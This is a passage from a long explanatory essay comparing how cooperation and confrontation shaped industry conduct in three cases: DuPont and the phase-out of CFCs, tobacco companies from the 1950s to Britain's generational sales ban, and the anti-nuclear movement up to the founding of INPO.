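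In 1986, schoolchildren confronted McDonald's about its foam packaging, Greenpeace campaigned at factories belonging to DuPont and the German company Hoechst, and 79 European and American environmental groups called for an end to CFCs within ten years. In 1987, NRDC used government data to name the largest American emitters, including IBM, General Motors and the US Air Force.

In June 1986 Joe Steed, an environmental manager in DuPont's Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, used its knowledge of production trends to model future ozone loss. They found significant losses in almost every scenario in which production kept growing. Senior managers accepted their advice, and in September DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs.

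This was insider engagement in the most literal sense, and it worked when the outside threat was strong. EPA officials were publicly saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The Alliance, which the industry had created to fight regulation, now helped DuPont persuade its customers.

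DuPont wanted a treaty because an American law alone would have given European producers more of the market, as the spray ban had done. Those producers suspected that DuPont had secretly found a substitute. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted ten. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC use and then required countries to halve it by the end of the century.

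The scientific evidence grew stronger almost at once, as research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which the chlorine cycle produces. But on 4 March 1988 Heckert, by then chairman, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review on which McFarland was the only industry member, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

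DuPont said that the science had decided the matter, and one executive testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, found that managers knew the panel's findings would bring tighter rules, and that a vice-president argued a competitor would take the credit if DuPont did not go first. An ICI executive said it had long been clear that CFCs would disappear. In their view, DuPont made its real choice in 1986, and the events of March 1988 only sped it up.

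The announcement was still risky for DuPont. Its leading replacement for refrigeration, a compound called 134a, faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry". The company had recently found that a promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont gave no firm date for ending production.

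### Friendly talks and a British boycott

In April 1988 fifteen makers of foam food packaging pledged to stop using fully halogenated CFCs by the end of the year. These compounds contain no hydrogen, so they don't break down before they reach the stratosphere. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the companies reached the agreement in meetings with the EPA, NRDC, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Defense Fund. Joseph Bow, an industry spokesman, said that "no one was hitting anybody over the head".

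But McDonald's, the target of the schoolchildren's campaign, had warned suppliers that it would stop buying packaging made with CFCs, and Bow admitted that they did not want to lose such customers. Some American cities had also banned the containers. The campaign against McDonald's and the cities' bans helped create the threat, and cooperative meetings settled how the suppliers would respond. The concession was cheap, because DuPont and another producer were already selling a substitute that cut the damage to ozone by 95% and cost only slightly more. It was also small, since these companies accounted for about 2% of American CFC use.

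In Britain, where sprays still contained CFCs, Friends of the Earth revived the consumer boycott. It told shoppers which brands were CFC-free and threatened a boycott of the rest. Early in 1988 the country's leading makers of aerosol toiletries promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1989. European aerosol makers later volunteered to cut their use by 90%. Andersen and colleagues note that European companies had been selling CFC-free sprays in the United States since the American ban, while telling their own governments that no alternatives existed.

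### Engineers on the treaty's panels

The 1987 agreement to halve CFC production would still have let a great deal of chlorine into the air, and Falkner calls it a partial and unsatisfactory solution. But it let governments revise the limits as knowledge improved. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, organised four panels to advise governments, one each on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The panels published their findings without political censorship.

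Tolba allowed industry and military engineers to join the technology panel, and favoured people from organisations that had already pledged to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. This mattered because an engineer whose employer has promised to stop using a solvent needs to find a replacement anyway, and gains if competitors have to switch too. A lobbyist for companies that want to keep the solvent has an incentive to report that no replacement exists.

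Producers also cooperated outside the panels, where thirteen of them began to pool tests of the new chemicals' toxicity and environmental effects. DuPont revived its research, committing over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra costs for developing countries. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to move faster, and President George Bush then brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

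Customers often moved faster than the chemical companies expected or wanted. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to methods that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent. One manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that his firm preferred to move at its own pace because "the writing was on the wall". Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 about 85% of the old uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had been replaced by other technologies, better containment or doing without, and only 15% by new fluorinated gases.

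The companies had expertise, but they also had an interest in selling their own products. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. It told Congress that HCFCs were essential for refrigeration. Congress limited them anyway in 1990, and in 1992 governments added them to the treaty.

### Profit, pressure or expertise?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw more profit in substitutes than in CFCs. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. But customers would not pay that price until governments removed the cheaper CFCs from the market, so DuPont needed regulation to create demand. The higher price would add little to the cost of a refrigerator. If a refrigerator held half a kilogram of CFC at $1.50 a kilogram, a typical price at the time, its coolant would cost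 75 cents. A substitute ten times as expensive would add $6.75 to the cost of a machine that sold for hundreds of dollars.

The inequality changed for refrigeration once a treaty bound DuPont's rivals too. If DuPont had given up CFCs alone, its customers would have bought them from ICI, and it would have lost the whole business. The treaty made the same step far cheaper and possibly profitable. A long deadline lowered the cost further, since refrigerator makers could redesign compressors as they brought out new models.

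Profit does not explain the timing, however. DuPont could have sought the same advantage in 1980, but it fought regulation instead. By 1986 the ozone hole and the prospect of a strict American law had made its CFC business look doomed. Maxwell and Briscoe accept this, and conclude that political values, science and economic incentives were all necessary. The profits were also disappointing, because Congress taxed the windfall that scarcity brought to CFC producers and the electronics industry abandoned the most lucrative part of the remaining market.

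Greenpeace says DuPont's strategy was to deny the problem, delay action, dominate the market for replacements and dump the old products on poorer countries. Heckert's letter and the abandoned research support the charges of denial and delay. As for dumping, a 1992 DuPont advertisement promised an early end to CFC sales only in the United States and "other developed countries", and the treaty let developing countries use CFCs until 2010. Greenpeace's account explains less well why DuPont went beyond the treaty in 1988 and asked for faster cuts in 1991. Greenpeace could reply that DuPont wanted to dominate the new market, but that is close to Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much credit DuPont deserves.

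Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to expert assessment and to how companies responded to it. The treaty's limits led companies to look for alternatives, and their engineers told the technology panel what they had found. The panel's reports then showed governments that deeper cuts were feasible, and those cuts led companies to look again. Falkner describes a similar process but stresses the power it gave to industry, which had a large say in which chemicals replaced CFCs and how quickly. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which drew on more than 35 interviews, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with persuading the American government and DuPont, which changed the choices facing everyone else.

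Parson's account fits the years after 1987 best. In under three years the limits went from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out, and they covered industrial solvents and other chemicals that consumers had never boycotted. His account is weaker on why companies faced limits at all. The ozone hole and the threat of American regulation seem indispensable to explaining that, and campaigners helped to sustain the threat. Their direct victories came in sprays and food packaging, where changing was cheap. Their largest effect may have been indirect and unintended, because the spray boycott made CFCs so unprofitable that DuPont had less reason to defend them a decade later.

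### How well the treaty has held

Every UN member state had ratified the protocol by 2009. Countries that stayed out faced restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals, and developing countries that joined could draw on the fund. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, once common in foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They relied on measurements rather than on countries' own reports, which showed almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team traced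 at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by the end of that year emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

Chlorine leaves the stratosphere slowly. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to those before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The size of the hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica, and estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

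The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates now look optimistic. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. New research suggests that these emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The full text of the next international assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

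Governments have also had to deal with the chemicals that replaced CFCs. HFCs, such as the refrigerant 134a, contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them as well. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, just over half of it new money. They failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade or on more monitoring stations in the regions that have few.

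## What did cooperation and confrontation each achieve with tobacco companies?

CFC producers could replace one gas with another and hope to profit from the switch, but cigarette makers had no comparable substitute. Smoke caused the disease and nicotine kept customers buying, so any serious concession threatened their main product. Health officials still spent much of the 1960s and 1970s trying to work with the companies, but from the 1990s states and campaigners fought them.

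### The industry's own research committee

In December 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. They agreed to set up a research committee, and the firm ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In January 1954 the committee published newspaper advertisements promising to pay for research into smoking and to cooperate with public health officials.

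*How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt 2007) describes the strategy that John Hill, the PR firm's founder, proposed to the tobacco companies. Hill, who had given up smoking for his health, advised them against attacking researchers or simply declaring cigarettes safe, because the public would discount anything that looked like advertising. His staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, so that the industry could draw on the authority of science.

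Many of the companies' scientists accepted in the 1950s that smoking was unsafe, but the companies publicly maintained until 1999 that nobody had proved it harmful. Some insiders privately doubted that the research programme had much scientific value. The committee produced no safety rule and helped the companies delay one for decades, though it looked like cooperation.

### The search for a less hazardous cigarette

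The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), a government agency, made a more sincere attempt. In 1967 it began a programme to develop a less harmful cigarette, and it invited company scientists to help plan the work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of a similar arrangement in dental research, gives three reasons for the invitation: NCI officials assumed that the manufacturers wanted to sell safer cigarettes, the companies had expertise that the institute lacked, and they would have to make whatever it designed.

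The programme spent more than $50 million before it ended in 1980. Only 3% of that went to other research on smoking, such as how to help people quit. By 1977, public health critics were complaining that it did more for the industry than for the public, as the historian Mark Parascandola explains in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts* (2003).

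The aim was to cut tar. Tar is everything in the smoke particles except nicotine and water, and it contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. Regulators measured it with a machine that took identical puffs from every brand. Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by putting tiny ventilation holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. Machine readings for the average American cigarette fell from 38 milligrams of tar in 1954 to 12 in 1993, and from 2.7 milligrams of nicotine to 0.95.

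But unlike the machines, smokers who get less nicotine from each puff will puff harder, inhale more deeply or light another cigarette until they have had enough. Many also covered the holes with their fingers or lips. Researchers call this compensation, and the machine readings suggest it can cancel most of the benefit. The 1954 cigarette delivered about 14 milligrams of tar for each milligram of nicotine (38 ÷ 2.7), and the 1993 cigarette about 12.6 (12 ÷ 0.95). A smoker who took the same dose of nicotine from the newer cigarette would therefore have inhaled only about 10% less tar, although machine-measured tar had dropped by 68%. This estimate is rough because the ratio shifts with how hard a person smokes.

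The Surgeon General's 2010 report, CDC's *How Tobacco Smoke Causes Disease*, concludes that the redesigned cigarettes did not reduce illness or death. They may even have increased deaths, because some smokers who might otherwise have quit switched to "light" brands. Deeper inhalation may also help explain the rise in adenocarcinoma, once a less common form of lung cancer.

The companies knew about compensation long before health agencies did. In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher reported that people in a company study took in no less smoke from Marlboro Lights than from ordinary Marlboros. NCI did not conclude until 2001 that fifty years of design changes had brought no benefit to public health. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, withdrew the guidance that had let companies quote the machine's figures for more than forty years.

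A comparison with CFCs suggests that NCI went wrong by inviting companies that had promised nothing and would lose money if smokers quit, and then relying on them for the facts it most needed. The head of the UN Environment Programme, by contrast, favoured engineers whose employers had already promised to give up ozone-depleting chemicals.

Gio Gori, who directed the programme, still thought it had taken the right approach. In *Less Hazardous Smokes*, he called it "undeniable" that manufacturers could make progressively less hazardous cigarettes. He may be right about the engineering, but the threat of litigation helped discourage companies from pursuing it. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report*, note that the companies' own work on safer cigarettes faded in the 1980s, partly because their lawyers feared that selling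 one "safer" brand would expose the company to lawsuits over the others.

### Britain's gentlemen's agreements

Britain also looked for a safer cigarette in the 1970s, through an official scientific committee. Its governments banned cigarette commercials on television in 1965, but they preferred to bargain over other advertising, and from 1971 they relied mainly on voluntary agreements with the companies. The companies agreed to print health warnings on packets and later accepted limits on posters and on advertising in some magazines.

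Ministers got these limits without passing a law, but the companies could shift their money elsewhere, and they put a good deal of it into sport. For nearly thirty years the BBC, which carries no advertising, broadcast a world snooker championship named after Embassy cigarettes. In 2002 Parliament replaced the agreements with a law banning almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and the last big sponsorships ended in 2005.

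This is roughly what Fleckinger and Glachant's model of voluntary agreements would predict, because for most of those three decades the companies had little reason to expect a harsh law.

### Leaked papers and state lawsuits

American smokers and their families sued the tobacco companies hundreds of times between the 1950s and the early 1990s and collected nothing. The companies argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. This avoided the companies' defence, because the state itself had not chosen to take the risks. Most other states filed similar suits.

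That same spring, seven tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of internal papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied such papers while working for a law firm that represented the company. In one paper, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The university put the papers online in 1995, after the company failed in court to get them back.

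*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, by Landman and Glantz, reports that the industry retaliated against Glantz for his role by using third parties to attack him in advertisements and in court, and by trying to get Congress to cut off his research funding. Glantz co-wrote this account of his own treatment, though it draws on documents.

The lawsuits made far more public than Williams did. In American courts, each side can demand the other's relevant records, a process called discovery. Minnesota used it to obtain tens of millions of pages, and its 1998 settlement gave the public access to them. That is why the 1975 memo about Marlboro Lights is available. NCI had met with company scientists for more than a decade without learning what the lawyers and Williams revealed in about four years.

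### What the settlement bought

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states, including Mississippi and Minnesota, had already settled. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years, a total given in HealthDay's *Tobacco Industry Worked to Thwart Lung Cancer Link* (2005). They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing, closed the research body that had grown out of the 1954 committee, and paid for a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking. In return the states dropped their claims.

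The sum works out at about $8.2 billion a year, or about 36 cents for each of the roughly 23 billion packs Americans were then buying annually. The leading companies promptly raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, so in effect smokers paid. This was not much of a punishment for the companies, though it probably did some good, because higher prices lead some people to smoke less.

The settlement also gave states an interest in the industry's survival, because the payments they receive rise and fall with cigarette sales. They did not have to spend the money on preventing smoking, and most spent little of it that way. The marketing limits have fared better, as they are still in force and courts can enforce them. The companies responded much as they had in Britain, by moving their budgets to something the agreement did not cover, this time mostly price discounts in shops.

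Much of the long decline in American smoking came before the settlement and can't be attributed to it. The share of adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to 24% in 1998, after decades of health warnings, rising taxes and bans on smoking indoors.

The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. In August 2006, relying heavily on the companies' internal documents, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of light cigarettes. But an appeals court had already ruled out the government's demand for $280 billion in past profits, so she could only restrain future conduct. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After eleven years of argument over the wording and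 other details, the first corrections appeared in November 2017.

### Advertisements that attacked the companies

The settlement's foundation launched a national advertising campaign called "truth" in 2000, modelled on one that Florida had begun two years earlier. The campaign attacked the manufacturers, often with their own past statements, rather than telling teenagers what to do. In its best-known commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco. The settlement had barred the foundation from vilifying the companies, and one of them, Lorillard, accused it of doing this. Delaware's supreme court sided with the foundation in 2006.

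Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking prevalence*, made use of the fact that some parts of the country saw more of the campaign than others. Each spring from 1997 to 2002, a national survey asked about 50,000 students, mostly aged 13 to 18, whether they had smoked in the past month. The researchers matched the answers to the amount of "truth" advertising in each of 210 television markets, measured in gross rating points. These are the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the number of times it was reached, so an advertisement seen five times by 60% of teenagers scores 300. The researchers also allowed for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control and differences in family background.

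Smoking among these students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, a drop of 7.3 percentage points. In the model, it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign. The difference of 1.6 points is about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates prevention programmes.

The timing supports the finding, since the effect was negligible a few months after the launch and clear a year later. But the advertising was not randomly assigned to markets, and the students reported their own smoking. Cheryl Healton, one of the paper's five authors, was also president of the foundation that ran the campaign. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "promising" and advises caution, because the effects of a national campaign are hard to separate from those of local laws and school programmes.

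The gains may also have been temporary. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that, after Florida's campaign lost its funding, smoking had risen significantly by 2006 among those aged 16 and over. A later study of the national campaign, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no evidence that students who saw more of it in their last year of school were less likely to have started smoking by 19 or 20.

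It is also unclear whether the campaigns worked because they attacked the companies, or whether any well-funded advertising would have worked. Three American trials randomly assigned school students to watch different kinds of anti-smoking advertisement. Advertisements about the industry's manipulation did not reduce students' intentions to smoke, but in one trial, advertisements showing how smoking had damaged people's lives did. However, a few viewings in a classroom are a poor substitute for a campaign that lasts for years, and in the trial where the advertisements about damaged lives worked, only about a third of the students correctly identified the ones about the industry.

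Philip Morris's own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", provided an accidental comparison with the "truth" campaign. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that teenagers who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the company's advertisements were more likely to say they would smoke soon, although no more likely to start. A cigarette maker had little reason to make good anti-smoking advertisements, so the comparison is better evidence about who should run such campaigns than about what they should contain.

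### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

After the settlement, the largest American cigarette company began to present itself as a partner. According to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017), it paid for programmes to help young smokers quit because it was worried about regulation, the same reason it had taken up youth smoking prevention. It also publicly supported a federal law on tobacco.

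Tan and colleagues traced the tobacco companies' planning through about 1,000 internal documents. In 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the Institute of Medicine, a respected scientific body, how to assess tobacco products that might do less harm. The companies were fighting the FDA in court, but an internal Philip Morris presentation that year called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unanswered scientific questions. Philip Morris hired consultants and had lawyers compile profiles of the members of the institute's committee. A company manager suggested additional members, all with links to the industry. Tan and colleagues say that the committee might have reached the same conclusions anyway, but the companies were pleased with its report.

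In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco unless Congress granted it. Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading health group, both backed a bill to grant that authority, while the other big cigarette makers opposed it. The bill, which became law in June 2009, let the FDA set standards for cigarettes and review new products, and banned labels such as "light". But the FDA may not ban cigarettes outright or require companies to remove all the nicotine from them, and the law's ban on flavoured cigarettes exempted menthol.

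Philip Morris's rivals called the 2009 Tobacco Control Act the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising and new products protect the leading brand. Some health researchers objected that the law made cigarettes appear government-approved while leaving the most dangerous tobacco product on sale. Its defenders answered that Congress would never have passed a ban, and that a regulator with legal powers could achieve more over time than further settlements. Philip Morris's support made the bill easier to pass.

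The record of the 2009 Tobacco Control Act offers evidence for both sides. The law is binding and still in force, and it ended the "light" and "low-tar" labels that had misled smokers for forty years. But the FDA has been slow to use the law's strongest powers. It did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

### A treaty that keeps the industry out

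Governments outside the United States drew a harsher lesson from the documents. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty on tobacco control in 2003, which more than 180 parties have joined. The United States signed but never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Its guidelines, agreed in 2008, start from the principle that the conflict between the industry and public health is "irreconcilable". They advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary, to do so openly and to refuse partnerships. *There is no place for Tobacco Industry sponsorship in Continuing Professional Development* points out that professional bodies are supposed to turn down industry money for training.

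WHO follows the same policy. In 2019 a foundation funded by Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, offered to work with WHO on reducing smoking. *Public health round-up* reports that WHO's director-general refused and urged governments to do the same.

*Identifying misleading corporate narratives* credits the treaty article with making it harder for companies to influence policy directly. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because countries that keep the industry at a distance probably also care more about tobacco control. The treaty's wider effect has been uneven. By 2014 the least developed countries had legislated only 45% of the policies it recommends, compared with 70% in rich countries.

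Distrust has drawbacks too. After the low-tar failure, American health bodies became reluctant to tell smokers that any tobacco product was less dangerous than another, according to *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*. But some products are less dangerous, and the Surgeon General's 1964 report openly said that pipe and cigar smokers ran much less risk of lung cancer than cigarette smokers. A rule against listening to companies protects officials from being misled by another product like Marlboro Lights, but it could also lead them to dismiss one that would save lives.

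### Britain's generational ban

Britain has since gone further than the settlement or the American law by restricting who may ever buy cigarettes. The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) explains that from 1 January 2027 shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even after they turn 18. The minimum age will in effect rise by a year every year, reaching 41 by 2050. Ministers also banned the sale of all vapes and other nicotine products to under-18s from October 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026).

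Campaigners and at least one cigarette company welcomed the Tobacco and Vapes Act. *New year, new smokefree future*, by Action on Smoking and Health, called it the beginning of the end for smoking. In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Peter Nixon (2026), who runs Philip Morris International's British business, called it a step forward. He was writing for a magazine read by civil servants while the government was still working out the detailed rules. The company has less to lose than such an ambitious ban suggests, because it can still sell cigarettes to its existing adult customers, and vapes and nicotine pouches to younger ones.

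The ban has already survived one change of government, since the Conservatives proposed it in 2023 and Labour passed it. New Zealand's parliament passed a similar law in December 2022, but a new coalition repealed it in February 2024, before it had stopped any sales.

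## Did the fight over nuclear power make it safer or only rarer?

Opponents of smoking wanted people to smoke less, so they could count any law that cut sales as progress. Among opponents of nuclear power, though, some wanted safer reactors and stricter inspectors, while others wanted no reactors at all. A movement can reduce the number of plants built without making any plant safer, and if coal replaces the electricity they would have produced, more people may die.

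The worst danger is a loss of cooling. Even after a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating its fuel, and without water the fuel melts and may release radioactive material. Better equipment, training and inspection reduce that danger, and closing the reactor removes most of it.

### Similar protests, different results

In the 1970s opponents of nuclear power marched, sued and occupied building sites in several rich democracies. Herbert Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to explain why similar movements had different results. He looked at how easily newcomers to each political system could influence a decision, through parties, legislatures, hearings and courts, and how well the government could carry out a policy once it had chosen one.

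| Country | Open to opponents? | Able to carry out its policy? | Average delay to plants by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | 86 months |
| France | No | Yes | 16 months |
| West Germany | No | No | 56 months |

The delays are for plants originally due to open between 1976 and 1980. French opponents found no large party willing to stop the programme, and no ministry had to consider their objections. The government kept building, and by the end of the 1980s reactors supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity. In Sweden, the Centre Party came out against nuclear power and led the government from 1976. After a referendum in 1980, parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010.

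American opponents of nuclear power could use hearings, lawsuits and state ballots, but no central authority could settle the question either way, so each plant led to its own long dispute. In West Germany, all the main parties supported nuclear power at first. Protesters there occupied a site at Wyhl in 1975, fought the police at other sites and eventually helped found a new party, the Greens.

Lawsuits alone explain less than one might expect. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Boyle (1998) found in *Political Frames and Legal Activity* that French opponents also sued a good deal. Lawsuits slowed construction mainly where a judge or licensing board could hold up the work while the case was pending.

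The comparison has only one country for each of its four combinations, so any other difference between the countries could account for the results. France, for example, had one state-owned utility building nearly identical reactors, while dozens of American utilities ordered different designs. The labels are also debatable. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* puts Germany among the countries whose official channels helped opponents, because opponents could use its courts, its federal system and its law on nuclear waste. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, looked at 18 countries before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and also found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions within the elite and whether the movement's goal was achievable.

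### Critics who knew the reactors

A long delay makes a plant safer only if someone uses the time to fix something. In the United States, some of the most useful criticism came from scientists and engineers who could say what needed fixing.

Scientists and students at MIT founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969. Two years later its members, including the physicist Henry Kendall, argued that nobody had shown that emergency cooling systems would work. In small-scale government tests, the emergency water had failed to reach the model core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, held hearings from 1972 into 1973, and some of its own experts admitted to doubts. The commission then lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and required stricter calculations from companies. The change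 was modest, but it was binding and dealt with the main hazard.

On 2 February 1976, three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric, a leading reactor manufacturer, and said publicly that nuclear power was too dangerous. Bridenbaugh had been reviewing whether the company's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive steam, could withstand the forces of a serious accident, and had wanted some plants to close during the review. Robert Pollard, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation the year before, resigned the same month and joined the Union of Concerned Scientists.

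Owners later strengthened their Mark I containments under orders from the NRC. The resignations probably helped, although General Electric and the utilities had already begun studying the problem. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 also had Mark I containments, though a different weakness mattered there.

The General Electric engineers also campaigned for a California ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Voters rejected it two to one in June 1976. But days earlier, the state legislature had passed a milder law that blocked new plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and nobody has started building a nuclear plant in California since.

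Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* describes two camps in the wider movement. One intervened in licensing hearings and put moratoria on state ballots, and the other took non-violent direct action at the plants. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested about 1,400 protesters in May 1977. The reactor opened anyway in 1990, after its main owner went bankrupt and the companies behind it cancelled a second unit.

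### Three Mile Island and the cost of delay

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading indicator, the operators thought the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped.

The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Insider engagement failed in this case. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the company failed to act, and no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

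The accident did not cause the collapse in new orders. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only a handful a year from 1975, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7% a year to about 3%, which lengthened the time it takes demand to double from ten years to more than 23. Many planned plants were therefore no longer needed. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) reverses the usual story, arguing that the industry's financial trouble came before the protests and that its supporters' political efforts to defend it gave protesters a visible target.

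Protest and regulation mattered more for plants already under construction, where the delays they caused multiplied the effect of high interest rates. Suppose a utility has borrowed and spent $1 billion on a plant when a dispute delays it by four years. At 6% interest, the delay adds about $262 million to the debt. At 14%, a plausible rate for a weak utility around 1980, it adds about $689 million. Protesters would deserve some of the credit for the larger figure, but not all of it.

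Three Mile Island also led to new requirements. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, ordered changes to equipment and training, and required emergency plans for the surrounding area. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to help plan an evacuation around the new Shoreham plant. The plant's owner had expected to spend less than $100 million and ended up spending about $6 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had run at full power. The evacuation rule was a safety measure, and the county had reasonable doubts about moving people off a crowded island, but the result at Shoreham was one fewer plant.

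Piazza and Perretti (2019) studied protests at American nuclear plants and found that protest increased after a reactor was cancelled, probably because the victory encouraged activists to stay mobilised. Utilities had little reason to expect that concessions would satisfy opponents who wanted to close the whole industry.

### How the industry inspects itself

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island blamed people and attitudes more than equipment, and in October 1979 it told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. The political scientist Joseph Rees gives the fullest account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

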